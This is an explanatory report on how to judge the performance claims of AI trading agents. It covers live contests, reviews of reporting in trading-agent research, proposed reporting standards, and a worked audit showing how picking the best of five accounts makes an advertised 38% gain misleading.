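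The comparison covers only four days and 353 round trips by agents. The agents bet on rising prices more often than the human traders did, so a falling market would account for part of the gap. The human traders came from Hyperliquid's leaderboard, which may leave out people who lost everything and stopped trading. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the fleet did badly over those four days, but only weak evidence of how agents compare with people in general.

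The group's analysis of 6,400 closed positions from June and July is more reliable because it looks at how the agents lost money. The agents chose a median leverage of 5x whether a coin's price was calm or volatile. The median position lost 0.11% in the calmest sixth of cases and 0.98% in the most volatile sixth, while the liquidation rate rose from 0.7% to 4.3%. Agents that followed recent price trends at the highest trading frequency accounted for about 11% of positions and 62% of liquidations.

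Within a day of opening, 43% of positions could have shown a gain of at least 3%, but nearly half of those closed at a loss. This measure uses hindsight, since no trader knows when a price has peaked. The median position lasted only about two hours, so some of those gains may have become possible only after the agent had closed the position.

The group replayed the positions with a fixed exit rule, an automatic sale after a 2% loss or a 4% gain, and the average result improved by 0.39 percentage points. About 60% of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations. Still, none of the 16 exit rules the group tested made the average position profitable.

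The settings around the model strongly influenced these results. Each step up on the user's risk slider added 0.425 to an agent's leverage. Agents also saw a list of nine coins with large price moves or high volume, and 46.5% of their purchases and short sales were in those coins, compared with 8.9% if they had chosen at random from the available coins. Coins ranked third among gainers got 1.75 times as many trades as coins ranked fourth, which were not shown to the agents. A contest that ranks models under one prompt therefore partly tests that prompt, and a different list of coins might change the ranking.

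The DX group is reporting on its own products, and outsiders cannot inspect most of the raw data, which contain users' identities. Anyone can check the first fleet's trades, which are on a public blockchain. The group has published losses, retracted three of its earlier findings and disclosed the generous assumptions in its paper-trading engine, which makes its figures more believable. But it has a commercial interest in its interpretation, because Barton and colleagues argue that the way to improve results is to build better software around the model and to train models on records like theirs, which is the group's business.

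### Funds run by language models

A fund with audited accounts would be better evidence than a contest. An auditor checks the value of its holdings and its fees, and its record runs as long as the fund does, so nobody can end it after a good week. Published audits would remove much of the doubt about the reported figures, but they would not show whether the results came from luck.

Intelligent Alpha manages a fund that relies on language models. A ThinkAdvisor article mentions the firm but gives no return for the fund. It does describe the firm's benchmark, in which ten models receive company filings and analysts' forecasts, can run up to ten web searches, and then predict the direction of earnings estimates. ChatGPT was right 68% of the time in the fourth quarter of 2025, the best result so far.

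That is a much better record than the trading contests show, but the task is different. A share price already reflects what most investors expect, so a correct forecast earns money only if it is better than theirs. Intelligent Alpha's founder, Doug Clinton, says the models tend to improve with each release. Investors would need to compare the fund's net return with an index's to know whether they benefit from that improvement.

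Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue Management, wrote that no AI trading bot he tracks has shown a lasting edge. He also expects that when such strategies start to work, nobody will hear about it for a while, because traders will earn more by using them than by publicizing them. He may be right, but hedge funds that did not report their returns to databases did worse on average than those that did, so a lack of published results is not evidence of success.

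### What a live record can settle

All the tests in this section ran at live prices, so the models could not have remembered the outcomes. Alpha Arena and DX Terminal Pro also used real money, so they measured actual trading costs, which the simulated tests could not.

No one can rerun a live period. An auditor who doubts a backtest can repeat it with a new random seed, a higher fee or a different model. After a live contest, the auditor can resend the saved prompts to the model to see how its replies vary, but cannot place the new orders in the market as it was then. Testing those orders against recorded prices would be a backtest, which relies on the assumptions about fills that a live test was meant to avoid.

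Recorded prices would be wrong for a second run in markets small enough for the agents' own orders to move prices, as in DX Terminal Pro. If the model had replied differently to the 1,544 accounts that bought FEET, the token's price would have changed for everyone, and so would the agents' later prompts.

Organisers have to plan any repetition before a contest starts. They can give each model several identical accounts and run them at the same time, which shows how much of a gap between two models comes from randomness in their replies. Alpha Arena gave each model one account in the first season and one under each set of rules in Season 1.5. Giving each model five accounts in the first season would have raised the total stake from $60,000 to $300,000. All 30 accounts would still have traded through the same 17 days, so they would not have shown how the models perform in other market conditions.

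New models cannot enter old contests either. If a model released in 2027 makes 10% in a later season, that return doesn't show that it would have beaten Qwen in October 2025, because the market was different. A fair comparison requires running the old model again alongside the new one, if its provider still offers it.

The remaining obstacle is that arenas tend to be too short to measure performance reliably. ThinkAdvisor suggests they may be short because most of the models lose money. By the earlier calculation, an agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about eight years to demonstrate it reliably. Alpha Arena's first season lasted 17 days, and within a month a newer version of Grok had replaced the old one.

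## Writing and checking a credible performance report

Alpha Arena's organisers could have supplied the missing benchmark and resolved the conflicting final balances by publishing a few more lines with the results. Academic papers on trading agents often omit similar details. In 2026 several research teams reviewed these papers and tallied which details the papers reported.

### What published studies report

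For the first version of their survey, from May 2026, Xia and colleagues checked 19 studies in which a system produced trades and the researchers tested those trades against a market. They also graded how easily someone else could repeat each study, on a scale with four levels. Fifteen studies got the lowest grade and none got the highest. In a revised version, Xia and colleagues added 61 newer studies, and the share of studies that reported the basics rose sharply:

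| What the study reports | First 19 studies | 61 added studies | All 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates that separate development from testing | 2 | 48 | 50 |
| Trading costs | 1 | 46 | 47 |
| How it chose its assets and treated those that disappeared | 1 | 47 | 48 |
| When orders fill | 11 | 36 | 47 |

The rise does not show that reporting improved within a few months. Xia and colleagues found the first 19 studies through several databases and reference lists, and rechecked some of their coding. They took the other 61 from a single preprint server and coded them in one pass. They warn that both differences could affect the counts.

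Yao and Zheng narrowed 68 candidate records to 30 studies and marked each one on five items as fully reported, partly reported or missing. Their published totals combine full and partial marks. Counting the full marks separately, from their study-by-study tables, gives a less favourable result:

| Item | Fully or partly reported | Fully reported |
|---|---|---|
| When orders fill | 26 | 7 |
| Dated test periods, or data limited to what was known at the time | 25 | 12 |
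| A test on data held back from development | 21 | 13 |
| Code, prompts or data released | 18 | 7 |
| Trading costs or turnover | 14 | 0 |

These counts come from the June version of the review. According to Zhang, a later version omits them pending validation, so they are provisional.

Xu and colleagues judged 18 papers on six threats to a trading claim: the timing of information, the model's memory, the choice of assets, costs, the selection of the reported configuration, and the range of market periods. Of the 108 judgments, 20 were not applicable, 24 found no relevant disclosure, and most of the rest were partial. No paper was adequate on any of the first five threats. For market periods, Xu and colleagues count four adequate papers in their text but six in their table, which includes FinCon and TiMi, two systems the text marks as partial.

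Marks like these depend on the reviewer. Both reviews marked seven papers on their treatment of costs. Yao and Zheng found no treatment of costs in any of the seven, while Xu and colleagues found partial treatment in two, FinAgent and CryptoTrade. The two teams may have read different versions of the papers.

Zhang left less room for judgment by fixing the list of papers, the questions and the analysis script before any coding began. Language models did the coding, and every answer needed a quotation that a script could find in the paper. This check guarantees that the quoted text exists, but the model may still have misread it. Of the 75 papers with a trading test, only five combined trading costs, a control for leaked information and a count of trials. The deflated Sharpe ratio needs the number of configurations searched. Of the 23 papers that gave only a count, ten gave that number, and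 the other 13 counted repeated runs of one configuration instead.

### What these reviews cannot show

None of the teams drew a representative sample, and a missing disclosure does not show how biased a study's results are. Omitting trading costs may have little effect if the strategy traded only twice in a year, for example. Even a fully documented study can contain a data error. Measuring the effect of an omission requires running the same backtest with and without the omitted item.

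In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how backtest conventions affect the results of models that trade on daily prices. They started with a clean backtest in which orders filled at the next day's open, then changed one convention at a time while keeping the data, model, portfolio rule and costs the same. The tests covered 2016 to 2024 and six families of models. Two changes greatly inflated the results. One used averages centred on the decision day, which include later prices. The other filled orders at that morning's open using information from later in the day.

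The inflation varied greatly from one convention to another, so the number of gaps in a report is a poor guide to the error in its return. An auditor who finds a gap should try to fill it and recompute the return. If that is impossible, the return is unproven but may still be right.

### Comparing the proposed standards

The reviewers also proposed standards for future studies. Yao and Zheng list nine items that a paper should report, including the model version, the prompts and the rule for retrying failed calls. Zhang asks for six lines that a reader could check in a minute. Xu and colleagues set out seven decisions, from defining the claim to estimating its uncertainty, and name the record needed to assess each one. For systems with several agents, Xia and colleagues recommend reporting each agent's role and permissions, and how the agents exchange messages and settle disagreements. They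 also suggest testing the system with one role removed at a time, because a gain may come from extra computing rather than cooperation.

In *OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026), agents manage a simulated $1 million in S&P 500 shares, and every run automatically produces several reports. One certifies whether the agent could have used later information. Another recalculates the return at several multiples of the actual trading cost, from zero to two. A third lists breaches of the investor's instructions, which the program has converted into numerical limits. For a "conservative" investor, for example, the limits are at most 5% in any one share and at least 10% in cash.

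Trading costs can change the conclusion about whether a model beat the market. Over 44 trading days from March to May 2026, Qwen3-Max earned 7.4% before costs and 4.8% after, while an S&P 500 fund earned 5.8%. If costs had been half as high, the model would have earned 6.1% and beaten the fund. A longer test might still reverse the ranking of models, and different trading rules can too. GPT-5 finished first when the agents built one portfolio and kept it, but last when they could trade every day.

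OpenPM's certificate compares the test dates with the training cutoff that each vendor states. This seems cautious for recent models. In HindsightBench, a study cited by Ren and colleagues, the actual knowledge of 2026 models ended three to six months before the stated date. The framework is weaker on selection and costs. Cai and colleagues revised their prompts on data that overlap the test, and their reports include a warning about this but no count of the trials. Cai and colleagues also leave out market impact, so they call their returns upper bounds.

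*The Alpha Illusion* (Ye, Han and colleagues, 2026), the source of the TradingAgents reproduction mentioned earlier, focuses on the conclusions researchers draw from their results. It attributes unreliable returns to leaked information, missing trading costs, and short tests combined with many attempts, and proposes six minimum reporting protocols. According to a passage harbourfrontquant quotes in *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, the protocols should let a reader tell whether a paper offers a historical backtest, a prototype, a deployable system or autonomous trading ability. Reviewers can then judge each claim by the standard of evidence appropriate to it.

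Ye and colleagues argue that three problems would remain even after a clean evaluation. A model's stated confidence is not a probability that is safe to bet on. A model that explains a trade well may still miscalculate its size. A model's preferences can also act as undisclosed market exposures, for example if it favours famous technology companies.

The table compares the standards whose individual items bear directly on a return claim:

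| Item | Yao and Zheng | Zhang | Xu and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | GIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of data and fills | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Not relevant to real accounts |
| Training cutoff | Model version only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not relevant to real accounts |
| Trading costs | Yes | Yes, with the break-even cost | Yes | Spread only | Yes |
| Cost of model calls | No | No | Yes | No | Only if customers pay it separately |
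| Number of configurations tried | No | Yes | Yes | Warning only | No |
| Every account or run | No | No | Yes, including failed runs | No | Every fee-paying discretionary account |
| Deposits and withdrawals | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The standards for research papers agree on dates and trading costs but assume no deposits or withdrawals. GIPS covers real accounts well but does not cover how many prompts a firm tried first. None of the five standards includes a regression on market exposure, although Zhang asks for a comparison with a benchmark or a matched random portfolio. Wang fills this gap by recommending that every return be reported with its alpha and the share of the account held in stocks.

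### From the first test to the published report

The standards complement each other, so an operator can combine them with the GIPS rules into one procedure.

Before the test, the operator writes and dates a short plan. It specifies the model, prompt and tools, the assets, the starting money, the benchmark, the start and end dates, the main measure of success and the rule for closing an account. It should also list every configuration the operator intends to try. The plan is useful only if the operator cannot quietly change it later, so they should deposit a copy somewhere with a public time stamp.

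*Track or Follow?* (2026) registered 73 trials of a trading system in advance, ran 71 of them and calculated a deflated Sharpe ratio for the result. Counting all 73 trials gives 0.41, and counting only the two main candidates gives 0.66. Both are well below the usual pass mark of 0.95. Reporting both values lets readers see how much the choice of count matters.

During the test, the operator keeps the record described earlier, with trades, cash flows, prompts, replies, restarts and interventions. Ren and colleagues suggest that a reviewer check whether a log is good enough by picking one decision and trying to reconstruct it from the records alone, including what the agent knew, what it replied and whether a person intervened. Researchers in the studies they reviewed most often recorded the agent's own reasoning, although it is the weakest evidence. They least often recorded confirmation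 from outside sources and repeat runs on identical inputs.

The operator should log each change to the plan and the reason for it. Zhang's review is a good example. Its analysis script first selected papers by the wrong criterion, which guaranteed that one result would be 100%. Zhang fixed the script, kept the faulty output and described the error in the paper.

The published report should open with the combined result for all accounts, after all costs, and state the dates and whether the money was real. It should then give the benchmark return, beta, and alpha with its interval, followed by the number of accounts and trials and the range of results across accounts. It also helps to label each main finding "firm" or "provisional", as Barton and colleagues do, and to cite withdrawn findings only as retractions. They call a finding firm if they had registered the analysis, allowed for trades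 on the same day moving together, and found that the result held when they removed parts of the system.

Three data files should accompany the report. One lists every account with its opening date, closing date and reason for closing. Another gives each account's value, deposits, withdrawals and costs for every day. The last lists every trial and its result, including the abandoned ones. From these files and public market prices, an outsider must be able to recompute:

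1. the return of each account and of all accounts together;
2. the net return at a higher trading cost, holding the trades fixed;
3. the benchmark return, beta and alpha;
4. the deflated Sharpe ratio, if the operator selected the agent from several trials.

If any of these comes out differently, the operator should correct the report and leave the old version visible.

### Matching the claim to its evidence

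A seller can truthfully make a modest claim with modest evidence. Problems arise when the evidence for a modest claim appears beside a bolder one, such as a backtest in an advertisement that promises income. Three levels cover most published claims:

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| It worked in a simulation | Inputs that pass a replay check; test dates after the training cutoff; assets chosen without hindsight; realistic costs and a break-even cost; a full list of trials; repeated runs | Whether real orders would have filled at those prices |
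| It worked live | Real money; every account from its launch; balances that match the broker's or blockchain's records; all costs; a log of interventions; a benchmark with similar market exposure | Whether skill or luck produced the result |
| It is likely to continue | Everything in the row above; an alpha clearly above zero after correcting for selection; results from more than one kind of market; the same agent still running; enough capacity for new customers' money | Whether the market will change |

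A claim that an agent made money in live trading needs no statistical test, because it describes what happened to particular accounts. Four profitable months are enough to support it, provided that the seller includes every account and does not imply anything about future results. A claim that the profits are likely to continue needs much more evidence, usually years of results.

Simulations with gaps can still support narrower claims. If the test period overlaps the period covered by the training data, the researcher can report how often the agent followed its instructions or how much it traded, because the agent's memory of later prices is less likely to distort these figures than to distort the return.

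### An audit of a 38% gain

Suppose a seller advertises an AI trading agent that gained 38% in 90 days. The seller supplies a broker's statement showing that an account grew from $10,000 to $13,800, with real trades and no deposits, so the percentage is correct.

The auditor then asks for the model provider's invoices. The agent uses $5 of model calls a day, so one account would have cost $450 over the 90 days, but the invoices total $2,250. The seller must have been running the equivalent of five accounts. When the auditor asks about the other four, the seller provides their statements too. All five accounts started on the same day with $10,000 each.

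| Account | Final balance | Return after trading fees | Return after model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $13,800 | +38.0% | +33.5% |
| B | $10,900 | +9.0% | +4.5% |
| C | $9,600 | −4.0% | −8.5% |
| D | $7,200 | −28.0% | −32.5% |
| E | $5,500 | −45.0% | −49.5% |
| All five | $47,000 | −6.0% | −10.5% |

The five accounts together lost $3,000 after trading fees, and $5,250 after the cost of model calls was also included. If the seller pays for the calls, the customers lost 6.0%, and the customers and seller together lost 10.5%. The report should give both figures. Over three months, model calls cost 4.5% of each account's starting money, a heavy burden for an account this small. *Can Agentic Trading Systems Pay for Their Own Intelligence?* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies whether agents earn back the cost of their model calls.

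Next, the auditor compares the result with the market, which rose 12% over the same period. A regression on the five accounts' combined daily returns gives a beta of 0.8. Ignoring interest on cash, that exposure would have earned 0.8 × 12%, or 9.6%. The accounts fell short of this by 20.1 percentage points. Ninety days give only a rough estimate of beta, but even with a beta of zero, the shortfall would be 10.5 points.

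The auditor doesn't need to check for model memory, because the agent traded live, but still has to consider luck, which could explain both the seller's best account and the overall loss. The five returns after trading fees have a standard deviation of about 32 points around their average of −6%. The best of five random draws from such a distribution would average about +32%, so account A's 38% is unremarkable.

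Even if the five accounts were independent, the same spread would give their average a standard error of about 14 points, so the 20-point shortfall would be only about 1.4 standard errors. The accounts share a model and a market, so they are probably not independent, and the true uncertainty is probably larger. The audit shows that the advertisement is misleading, but not that the agent is worse than an index fund.

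Even if accounts B to E were only tests of other prompts, as the seller might argue, the seller ran five trials and picked the best one after seeing the results, so the advertisement would have to mention all five. The fair way to test prompt A is to freeze it now, open new accounts and report their results from that date, whatever they are.

An accurate advertisement would state that five accounts of $10,000 each lost 6.0% in total over 90 days after trading fees, or 10.5% after model costs as well. It would add that individual accounts returned between −45% and +38% before model costs, and that the market gained 12%. It would not give a yearly rate. Annualizing account A's gain produces about 270%, and Titan also arrived at its 2,700% by annualizing.

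### Objections to auditing

Sellers can reasonably worry that disclosure gives away the strategy. According to a commentary on the website of the broker Interactive Brokers, language models shorten the time between discovering a strategy and copying it, so strategies built on public data may lose their profits sooner. Sellers therefore have a good reason to keep prompts and current holdings private, but not to hide account D, because its balances, costs and closing dates reveal very little about how the agent chooses its trades.

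An auditor can read the prompts under a confidentiality agreement. The seller can also publish a hash of each prompt, a short code computed from the text that changes if any character does. The hash reveals nothing useful about the prompt, but it lets the auditor confirm later that the seller has not rewritten it. Secrecy is a bigger problem for backtests, because outsiders need the code and data to run a replay check. A seller who wants to keep the method secret is better off making claims about live accounts, which other people's records can confirm.

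Formal GIPS verification would be too expensive for a small seller with five accounts of $10,000, but most of the procedure is saving files that the program already creates. The daily file for the five accounts would have 450 rows, and a competent outsider could recompute the returns in an afternoon. Running a 90-day simulation five times, with one decision a day, takes 450 model calls. At the 2 to 49 cents per decision that the DX Research Group measured, those calls would cost between $9 and about $220.

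AI can also do some of the checking. Ren and colleagues propose an audit agent that works only from records it cannot change and cites a record for every statement. Zhang's review gives some evidence that this could work. A second coder reread 18 of the papers without seeing the first coder's answers. The two agreed on costs every time, and on leakage and trial counts 89% of the time. An 11% disagreement rate is too high for a final verdict, so a person should check anything that changes the conclusion.

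The hardest objection is that markets change before a record is long enough to prove an edge, and it is correct. A modest edge can take decades to detect, so if an agent has one that lasts two years, its returns will never prove to anyone, including the seller, that the edge existed.

Sellers can respond by making claims that take less time to test. Within a few months, an operator can show what the agent costs to run, whether its orders fill near the expected price and whether it obeys its limits. When a new model replaces an old one, the operator can run both on small accounts for a while and publish the two records side by side.
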